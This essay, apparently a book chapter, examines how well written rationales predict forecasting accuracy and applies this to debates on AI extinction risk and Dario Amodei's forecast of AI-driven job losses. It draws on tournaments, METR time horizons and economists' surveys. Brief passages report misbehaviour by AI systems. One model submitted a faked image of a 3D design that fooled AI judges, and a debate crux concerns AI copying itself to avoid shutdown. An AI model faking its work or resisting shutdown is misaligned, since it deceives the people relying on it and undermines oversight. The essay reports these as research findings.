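For *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), Zong, Ritter and Hovy collected 55,099 forecasts with written reasons from 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. They ranked the users by accuracy and compared the top 500 with the bottom 500. The top 500 wrote about 69 words per forecast, compared with 47 for the bottom 500. They also quoted outside sources more often, hedged more, used less emotional language and wrote more about the past. Good forecasters tended to use phrases such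 as "it seems unlikely", while poor ones tended to use "it will be".

A program trained on forecasters' written rationales could tell the best forecasters from the worst about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 100 people it rated most highly from their first rationale alone, about two-thirds were in the more accurate half. The accuracy of their first forecast predicted this slightly less well, and nobody can measure that accuracy until the event is over.

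Zong and colleagues also studied 16,044 notes in which financial analysts predicted companies' earnings. This time they compared each analyst's better forecasts with the same analyst's worse ones, and their programs could tell them apart about 60% of the time. Unlike in the earlier comparison, the more accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements. Zong and colleagues suggest that skilled forecasters hedge more in general, but that any one person is more often right when feeling sure. This is a guess, since the sample included only 19 analysts. If it is right, hedging is a useful sign of accuracy when choosing between two people but a misleading one when choosing between two statements by the same person.

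In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) studied two habits of reasoning. The first is using a *comparison class*, a set of similar past cases. The *base rate*, how often something happened in those cases, gives the forecaster a number to start from. In response to a 2019 tournament question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile that summer, one forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which at least suggests how rare such launches are.

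The second habit is weighing opposing considerations and reaching a conclusion that accounts for both. Karvetski and colleagues distinguished this from piling up reasons on one side. They used software that looks for words such as "however" to detect weighing and "in addition" to detect piling up.

The correlations below show how closely features of a written rationale were related to accuracy, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Among 485 paid online workers in the 2019 tournament, the correlation was 0.20 for weighing both sides, 0.18 for using comparison classes and 0.11 for giving many reasons. The length of a rationale had a similar correlation, at 0.12. In the earlier IARPA tournaments, the correlation was 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for weighing both sides. Forecasters' own reports of whether they had used a comparison class were much less closely related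 to accuracy than the software's measure based on what they wrote (0.15 against 0.33).

### Scoring the reasoning with a language model

Counting words is a crude way to judge an argument. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (June 2026), Karvetski, Huang and colleagues described sixty patterns of reasoning in plain English and had GPT-4o score each rationale from 0 to 2 on every pattern. They combined these into a single quality score and tested it on 55,463 rationales from the IARPA tournament.

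The mark for argument quality had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a whole season. Older text-analysis methods had correlations of 0.06 and 0.39. The correlations for single forecasts are low partly because luck affects each one. If argument quality and accuracy both followed bell curves, the better-argued of two forecasts would be more accurate about 56% of the time, and the better arguer of two forecasters would be more accurate about 67% of the time.

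Accurate forecasters gave reasons that fitted their stated probability, considered how much time was left, and used concrete facts. The warning signs of an inaccurate forecast were near-certainty, looking for evidence on only one side, oversimplifying, relying on gut feeling and ignoring past cases. Forecasters explained causes in 77% of rationales but used past frequencies or other statistics in only 19%.

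The mark for reasoning was much more useful for identifying bad forecasts than good ones. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by quality of reasoning, accuracy rose steeply across the bottom three groups and hardly at all after that. A listener therefore has good reason to distrust a badly argued forecast, but learns little from the fact that one competent argument is somewhat more polished than another.

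Since the tournament's questions date from 2011 to 2015, GPT-4o's training data might have included their outcomes. The researchers therefore repeated the test on questions that were resolved in summer 2025, after the training data ended. The correlations were only slightly lower, at 0.16 and 0.46.

They also compared reasoning quality with other cues a listener might use. The season scores in this comparison give extra credit to people who answered more questions.

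| What the listener knows | Correlation with the accuracy of one forecast | Correlation with accuracy over a season |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| The model's mark for the reasoning | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| The length of the rationales | 0.03 | 0.30 |

These findings give some support to judging AI forecasts by their arguments. The argument was slightly more useful than the author's track record for judging a single forecast, although neither helped much. The track record was more useful for choosing an adviser for a whole year. Most people who make headlines with a forecast about AI have no scored track record, so their arguments may be the best evidence available.

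None of this proves that good reasoning causes accuracy. Conscientious people might take care over both their rationales and their forecasts, or people might reach a number by instinct and think of the reasons later. The best evidence of a causal link comes from the tournament's organisers teaching randomly chosen forecasters about comparison classes, averaging and common biases. Those forecasters became somewhat more accurate, and their rationales contained more statistical reasoning and more facts.

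### What readers reward

In the tournament's final season, forecasters rated one another's rationales for usefulness from 1 to 5, following a checklist from their training. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues compared these ratings with GPT-4o's marks on 5,190 rationales. The forecasters' ratings correlated with forecast accuracy at only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o's marks.

The raters sensibly liked facts and disliked gut feeling. But they also rated longer rationales higher (a correlation of 0.62), although longer rationales did not go with more accurate single forecasts. They almost ignored extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign of an inaccurate forecast when the researchers weighed the features together. The raters often disagreed with each other, even though they had all been forecasting the same questions.

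The comparison between GPT-4o and the human raters wasn't quite fair, because only GPT-4o saw the probability each forecaster had given. The human raters couldn't check whether the reasons fitted that probability. On the 2025 questions, where people rated how much a rationale helped them update their own forecasts, their ratings did slightly better than the model's on single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16). They still did worse at identifying accurate forecasters (0.33 against 0.46), and length was again the best predictor of a high rating.

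Trained readers therefore get something from an argument, but they also reward bulk, as the general public did in the experiments on AI persuasion.

Asking forecasters for better-looking arguments didn't improve accuracy much either. In the final year the organisers told some forecasters that they would be judged on how closely their rationales followed the training guidelines, not on accuracy. According to the 2022 study by Karvetski and colleagues, trained forecasters working alone wrote 62 words on average under this rule and 46 without it, and their accuracy scores were 0.00 and 0.01 respectively. Those in teams wrote 73 words under the rule and 54 without it, and scored 0.18 and 0.21. A statistical estimate covering all four years put the gain from the rule at 0.04 standard deviations, about half the gain from training.

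### Arguing in teams

Reasons may be more valuable when other people can respond to them. The organisers of the same tournament randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams of about fifteen, and in the first year they asked teammates to justify their forecasts to one another. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that, across the four years, teamwork raised accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, twice as much as training did. On a typical question, that would move a forecaster from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Teams of superforecasters did even better, but the organisers had chosen them for their accuracy.

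Team members' rationales cited more sources and weighed opposing considerations more often, which fits the idea that discussion improves reasoning. But teammates also share news stories, and people may work harder when colleagues are watching, so argument can't explain all of the difference. The estimate also covers only people who wrote at least ten rationales in a year, and the kind of person who does that may differ between teams and individuals.

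The questions also suited discussion. Most concerned events within a year. Someone on the team could often find a relevant fact about them, and everyone would soon learn who had been right.

### Four months of paid persuasion

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried the same thing on questions that nobody will be able to settle for decades. The organisers paid bonuses for rationales that persuaded others and for accurately predicting what other participants would say.

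Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups had similar short-run accuracy, so listeners can't dismiss either as the weaker forecasters.

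Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One recalled teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and replies that came more than a week later, after the participant had forgotten the details. Another had never changed anyone's mind in a comment thread and wished for calls. A third suspected that team loyalty made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some superforecasters may also have felt that the experts had little to teach them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the specialists he dealt with.

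The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), offer a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They write that the lack of movement is less puzzling if participants were ordinary people looking for support for what they already believed, rather than ideal reasoners patiently sifting the evidence, and if they did so more freely when they would never be embarrassed by the result. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those believers also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

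That evidence is also consistent with sound reasoning. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it far surpasses people would reasonably give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The evidence also covers only the worried forecasters, and the superforecasters changed their minds just as little.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

The Forecasting Research Institute tested some of these explanations with a smaller group in the spring of 2023, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants, who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists whom the institute found through its funder,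 Open Philanthropy, and through effective altruists. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so neither side was a fair sample of its profession.

The participants had eight weeks, with video calls as well as written discussion. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Their estimates moved like this:

| | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
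|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate caused little of even these small changes. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so laziness or misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

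Their main task was to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A typical pair, one from each side, started 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow that gap to 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5%.

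The answer to one question can change one person's forecast a lot and still do little to narrow the disagreement between two people. The institute gives the example of somebody at 25% who sees a one-in-five chance of a reassuring event. If it happens, their estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average weighted by these chances is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), as it must be, because anyone who expects to become less worried on average should be less worried already. If the other person also sees a one-in-five chance of the event, their estimate won't change on average either, and neither will the distance between the two, unless the answer could reverse which of them is more worried. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only when the two sides disagree about how likely each answer is.

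In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators. The 22 participants also found that learning about AI's near-term effects on the economy, or its progress in many skills, would do little to settle their disagreement. Sceptics would respond mainly to new lethal technologies or to AI systems visibly seeking power, and the concerned group to progress in making AI safe, so research that reassured one side might not change the other's view. Whether their own peers would change their minds was among the most informative questions for both groups.

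The two groups were closer than the headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. They disagreed mostly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

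### Where the arguments start

Two people can agree about how strong every argument is and still end up far apart. Suppose both accept that a new finding is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The finding doubles the odds for each of them, so the sceptic's estimate goes from 0.12% to 0.24% and the concerned participant's goes from 20% to 33%. They have reasoned in the same way, but the gap between them has grown in percentage points. To raise the sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 208 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't.

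The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners with the same starting probabilities can't go on disagreeing once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the theorem and adds that the assumption of shared starting probabilities is doubtful in real disputes. Persistent disagreement about AI risk therefore doesn't show that anybody is irrational, though we would also expect it if the organisers' less flattering explanation were true.

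In the collaboration, the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents. Both sides were using a comparison class, a habit that went with accuracy in the IARPA tournaments. Forecasters there could mostly agree on which past cases were relevant, as with North Korean missile launches. On AI, the two sides disagree mostly about which comparison class to use, and there is no record of past AI transitions to settle the choice. *The Extinction Tournament* also reports that the 2022 participants gave similar answers where there was clear past data and split over things that had never happened.

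The concerned group was also more willing to rely on arguments with many theoretical steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help in forecasting, so another one was unlikely to persuade them. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war too, so some of the disagreement seems to come from a general outlook on danger rather than from views about AI specifically.

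Scholars who run joint experiments with their opponents also seldom give up their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had data to argue about, whereas feedback on the accuracy of extinction forecasts is slow and good stand-ins for the distant outcome are hard to find, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

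The numbers themselves may be unreliable. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about the risk of extinction, people gave answers about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in so many") than when asked for a percentage. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities and were probably less affected, but nobody had tested this.

A listener who respects both groups might average their forecasts. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Averaging the odds instead, by multiplying 1 to 4 by 1 to 832 and taking the square root, gives about 1 to 58, or 1.7%. Neither method is obviously wrong, and the choice between them affects the combined forecast more than anything the participants said to each other in eight weeks.

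People may agree more easily on how to respond to the risk than on how large it is. One participant in the collaboration thought that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. A sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", though the median sceptic's estimate was about an eighth of 1%.

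## What does the norm say about forecasts of AI and jobs?

Forecasts about jobs are easier to examine than the forecasts of extinction that people argued about for eight weeks. Those people had no past cases that could settle the matter, whereas employers already use AI, governments publish employment figures every month and the deadlines for the job forecasts are close. Dario Amodei made the best known of these job forecasts, and LeCun replied that listeners should ignore Amodei and ask economists. A listener who follows the norm first works out what Amodei forecast and what would have to happen for it to come true.

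### What Amodei has said since May 2025

Amodei told Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a period that ends in May 2030. He gave no probability. He also imagined a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people are out of work.

*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Amodei's wording has shifted since then. In January 2026 he wrote that AI would displace people from less skilled work first and then from more skilled work, and might leave a lasting underclass. In May he sounded calmer, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job" and becomes about ten times as productive. In June he was alarmed again, suggesting that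 lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

Whether the May remark is a retreat depends on how much demand grows, and he gave no number for that. If each worker produces ten times as much, the number of jobs stays the same only if customers want ten times as much. If they want five times as much, half the jobs disappear, as in the original forecast.

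The two figures in that forecast are also hard to reconcile. American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and business and analytical occupations make up 20.4% of the labour force, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). If employers cut half of all those jobs, senior ones included, and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise to about 14%. Cutting only the junior half would raise it much less. A wider definition of white-collar work that included clerks and sales staff would bring the figure closer to 20%, but reaching 20% would probably still require heavy losses among other workers. A listener should therefore treat the forecasts about entry-level jobs and about unemployment as separate claims.

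### The forecast as a multiplication

Axios also describes how Amodei and others expect the losses to happen. AI companies keep improving their models while the government and the public pay little attention. Then, "almost overnight", business leaders notice how much AI could save them. They stop creating jobs, stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace staff with AI. Axios grants that earlier technologies eventually created more jobs than they destroyed and that AI might do the same, but expects this change to be faster and broader.

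The forecast about entry-level jobs then comes down to three numbers:

- the share of today's entry-level white-collar work that AI will be able to do as well and as cheaply as a person
- the share of that work that employers will hand over to AI before the deadline
- the share of the handed-over work that no new entry-level work replaces.

The share of jobs lost is the share of work AI can do, times the share of that work employers hand over to it, times the share of the handed-over work that new work doesn't replace. If these are 90%, 50% and 40%, the loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18%. These numbers are only an illustration, but changing them one at a time shows which ones matter most.

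| | AI can do it | Employers hand it over | No new work replaces it | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 18% |
| AI can do everything | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Employers move faster | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 29% |
| Little new work appears | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Amodei's figure | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 50% |

Amodei knows most about what AI will be able to do. But once the estimate of that is high, raising it further adds only two percentage points to the forecast. If employers hand over only half the work in time, he can be right only if AI can do all the work and no new work appears. Ballantyne would call this a hybridized question, and most of the remaining uncertainty lies outside Amodei's field.

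Multiplying middling values for the three numbers can easily understate the case for Amodei's forecast, because the numbers are likely to rise together. Better AI is easier for employers to adopt and can also do more of the new work. Suppose there is an even chance of two futures. In one, the numbers are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, and employers cut about 4% of the jobs. In the other, they are 0.95, 0.8 and 0.66, and employers cut 50%. Multiplying the average of each number gives a loss of 20%, but the average loss is 27%, and there is a 50% chance that Amodei is right.

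### How much of the work can AI do?

The best public evidence on how long a task AI can complete comes from METR's tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR estimates that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If that continued until May 2030, they would reach about 44 working years. Few people would rely on that number, but if the trend continues for even half that time, AI will be able to do nearly all work of this kind.

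Outsiders have checked METR's method. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the newest horizon, 27 hours, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

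ErnestScribbler is a pseudonym, and the post gives no credentials. But it links to the code, so anyone who can program can check the result, and it explains which bias the author couldn't test for without more data from METR. Other readers can at least see that the author found METR's growth rate sound and its exact levels doubtful, which someone trying to flatter or discredit METR would be unlikely to report.

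Much office work has no checkable answer. Companies can train models by trial and error on tasks a computer can mark, such as coding and mathematics, but this is harder for work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a reason to be cautious about asking a model to judge a forecast.

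The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, graphic design, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best AI system passed on 2.5% of the projects, and in July 2026 the best passed on 16.1%. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3%, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

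The human judges matter because AI judges overrated one model's results almost threefold when the Center for AI Safety tried them. That model had submitted a faked image of a 3D design, and only someone who opened the design file could tell. On these projects, unlike in programming, the time a person needs was a poor guide to how hard the work is for AI. A horizon of 27 hours on software tasks therefore doesn't mean that AI can do three days of a junior architect's work.

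Freelance projects also differ from jobs because the client has already decided what needs doing and written it down. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

Naam (2026) raises a stronger objection to extrapolating from tests in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with the task lengths that benchmark trends imply at an 80% success rate, and found the implied lengths 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A constant 41-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 19 months at METR's doubling rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the trends predict.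 If he is right, the 44 working years could shrink to weeks.

AI companies hold the most relevant evidence. METR studied how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a sign that AI may soon be improving itself, but Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Amodei can read the redacted parts, so his position gives him an advantage on the first of the three numbers. This fits the finding that company leaders have forecast AI's technical progress better than other groups.

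### Will employers hand the work over?

An AI that can do a task doesn't always replace the person who does it. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) quotes the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that one person has to do together. This explains why Hinton was right that AI would learn to read scans but wrong that it would replace radiologists. It's less clear whether bundling protects junior staff, since employers often give them the tasks that are easiest to separate, such as reviewing documents or preparing figures.

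Economists have been making similar arguments about their own profession. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in November 2026 that about ten people with AI could do much of the analytical work of the council, which had roughly 35 staff in his time. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), he was judging what AI can do, not proposing cuts. Turning his estimate into a forecast that 70% of government economists will lose their jobs would skip two of the three steps. Casey Mulligan, another former economist at the council, said that AI tools he had built for two federal offices helped increase demand for economists.

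Chicago Booth Review reports that people have taken up generative AI faster than any other technology with comparable data, including the personal computer and the internet. But using AI for some tasks is much less than handing over a job to it. Karger and colleagues give an estimate that people used generative AI in 3.35% of American work hours in 2024. The median economist in their survey expects 10.1% by 2030, or 24.2% if AI progresses very fast. These figures cover all work, and junior office workers will use AI more than nurses or roofers do. Even so, adoption would have to be far faster than these economists expect for employers to hand over 80% of what AI can do in entry-level office jobs by 2030.

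Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has looked at the company's records of how people use Claude. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found no occupation in the US Labor Department's database for which Claude handles all the tasks. The records are useful evidence, but only Anthropic can inspect them in full, and they don't cover the use of other companies' models.

Listeners should also ask what researchers mean when they call a job "exposed" to AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure. Two use records of what workers do with AI. The other three use experts' opinions, ChatGPT's own ratings or the skills in job advertisements, and they give higher figures because they don't measure whether anyone is using AI for the work. In Lichtenberg's report on the July statement, Slok says the five measures differ most on the jobs people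 worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

### What has happened to jobs so far?

Overall job figures show little sign of disruption from AI. On 14 October 2026 the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that tracks AI and work, reported no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes. In July, McCrory had found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. Lichtenberg reported that in June American job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, and that the unemployment rate was 4.2%, a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment.

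The evidence on young workers, which Karger and colleagues summarise, is more worrying. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and two co-authors found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Wages in those occupations rose, which suggests that firms were relying on fewer, more experienced people. Two economists studying Denmark found a similar fall among young workers, but it had little to do with whether their employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused part of it. McCrory also acknowledges that hiring of young people has weakened in exposed jobs.

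The fall is much smaller than Amodei's figure. In Brynjolfsson's payroll data, employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by a little over 4% a year. At 4% a year, it would fall by about 15% in four years. Employers would have to cut about 16% a year to halve it in that time. The slower decline fits Brynjolfsson's view in August that a job apocalypse was unlikely.

Calm job figures in late 2026 are only weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, since he described a sudden change and gave it up to five years. Suppose a listener thought in May 2025 that he had a 20% chance of being right. The chance that the figures would still look calm in late 2026 was perhaps 60% if he is right and perhaps 95% if he is wrong, so the listener's estimate should fall to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.76), or about 14%. If the figures still look calm at the end of 2028, when the chance of this under Amodei's forecast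 might be only 15%, the estimate should fall to about 4%.

These studies provide almost no evidence of how much new work will replace the work employers hand over to AI. That is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate because the new jobs don't exist yet. The main evidence is the history of earlier technologies, which LeCun relied on.

### What do economists expect?

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid economists and AI experts $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers adjusted the results. Only two of these economists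 were on the list of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists.

Everyone received descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and said how likely each was to be the best match. The groups largely agreed. Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a probability of 61%, AI experts 62%, superforecasters 55% and the public 59%. Economists gave rapid progress alone 14%. The participants then forecast economic figures, first on their own view of the future and then assuming each scenario. The median economist answered as follows:

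| | On the economist's own view | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Yearly economic growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds, 2030 | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% |

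The last row describes a large change, as Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would leave about ten million people out of the labour force by 2050. But although the right-hand column assumes AI that outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, nothing in it resembles Amodei's scenario of 10% growth and 20% of people without jobs.

These economists don't consider Amodei's forecast impossible. Each also gave a high estimate, a level they thought unemployment had only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median high estimate for 2030 was 9.9%, close to the bottom of Amodei's range. His forecast is therefore roughly what a typical economist would consider a bad outcome in an unlikely scenario.

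AI experts' forecasts don't support Amodei much better than economists' do. The experts' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 4.8%, or 7.0% with rapid AI progress. These differ from the economists' forecasts by 0.2 and 1 percentage points, respectively. On this question, whether a listener trusts economists or AI experts matters less than the dispute between LeCun and Amodei suggests.

Many of the economists said they expected so little because electricity, cars and computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of power and chips. A listener can judge some of these reasons without training. For example, a shortage of power stations limits the amount of AI that firms can run, but the same shortage in 2045 would be harder to explain. Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters may also have stayed too close to past figures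 because the survey displayed them prominently.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues used the survey to test this and came to the opposite conclusion. Their method starts from a rule about variance, a measure of how widely possible outcomes are spread. If U is unemployment and S is the scenario for AI progress, then

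Var(U) = E[Var(U | S)] + Var(E[U | S]).

The first term is the average spread within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the average outcomes of different scenarios. Karger and colleagues then divided each term into the uncertainty of individual economists and the disagreement between them. For unemployment in 2030 the parts were:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about unemployment in a given scenario | 81.0% |
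| Disagreement between economists about unemployment in a given scenario | 15.3% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.4% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.2% |

Suppose two economists both expect unemployment of 5% without rapid AI progress and 6% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are 5.1% and 5.3%. Suppose two other economists both give rapid progress a 14% chance and expect 5% unemployment without it, but one expects 6% with it and the other 12%. Their overall forecasts are 5.1% and 6.0%. The second pair's forecasts differ more than the first pair's, even though the second pair agree on how likely rapid AI progress is.

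There are reasons not to take the 0.2% literally. For this calculation Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so a dispute over which of those is likelier counts as a dispute about the economy. Each scenario also covers both office work and robotics, so two people who both say "rapid" may have different technology in mind. The researchers acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in mental work than in robotics. They also acknowledge that the survey may have missed people with the most extreme views about AI. Amodei is probably one of those people, so the result applies to disagreements among economists but not to their disagreement with him.

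Even so, the finding gives LeCun's advice some support, because the uncertain part of the question is largely economic and economists are a sensible group to ask. But the finding also means that economists disagree most on their own subject, and that each is very unsure of the answer.

### How do the 2030 scenarios compare with AI now?

The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has since improved enough that readers can check some of the scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. METR's result suggests public models have probably reached this level already, since they complete half of the tasks that take up to 27 hours. The match isn't exact, because METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs, and Karger and colleagues count an ability only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

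In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. At METR's doubling rate, AI would reach a 50% success rate on 40-hour tasks in about two months. But succeeding at almost all such jobs is much harder than succeeding at half, and the scenario also includes robots that wash dishes as fast as people and taxis that drive themselves anywhere. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, writes books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

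AI has therefore advanced faster at mental work than in the slow scenario, which economists gave a 39% chance of being the best match for 2030. The evidence on robots is thinner. Anthropic reports that its newest model has made substantial progress on robotics evaluations, but doing well on a test doesn't show that a robot could clear a stranger's kitchen. For Amodei's forecast, the part of each scenario about mental work matters more, because half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear without any robots.

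If a listener thinks economists underestimated AI and raises their probability of rapid progress from 14% to 40%, but keeps their estimates of unemployment in each scenario, the average forecast for 2030 unemployment rises only from about 5.1% to 5.4%. Respondents to a different panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than the survey's participants had, but their economic forecasts were little different. To agree with Amodei, economists would therefore have to change their minds about how quickly employers adopt AI or how much new work appears, as well as about AI's abilities.

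### Which economists?

In June 2026, three economists of the kind LeCun recommends disagreed in a Wall Street Journal debate about whether AI would cause a jobs apocalypse. They were Anton Korinek, Martha Gimbel and David Autor, whom LeCun had named.

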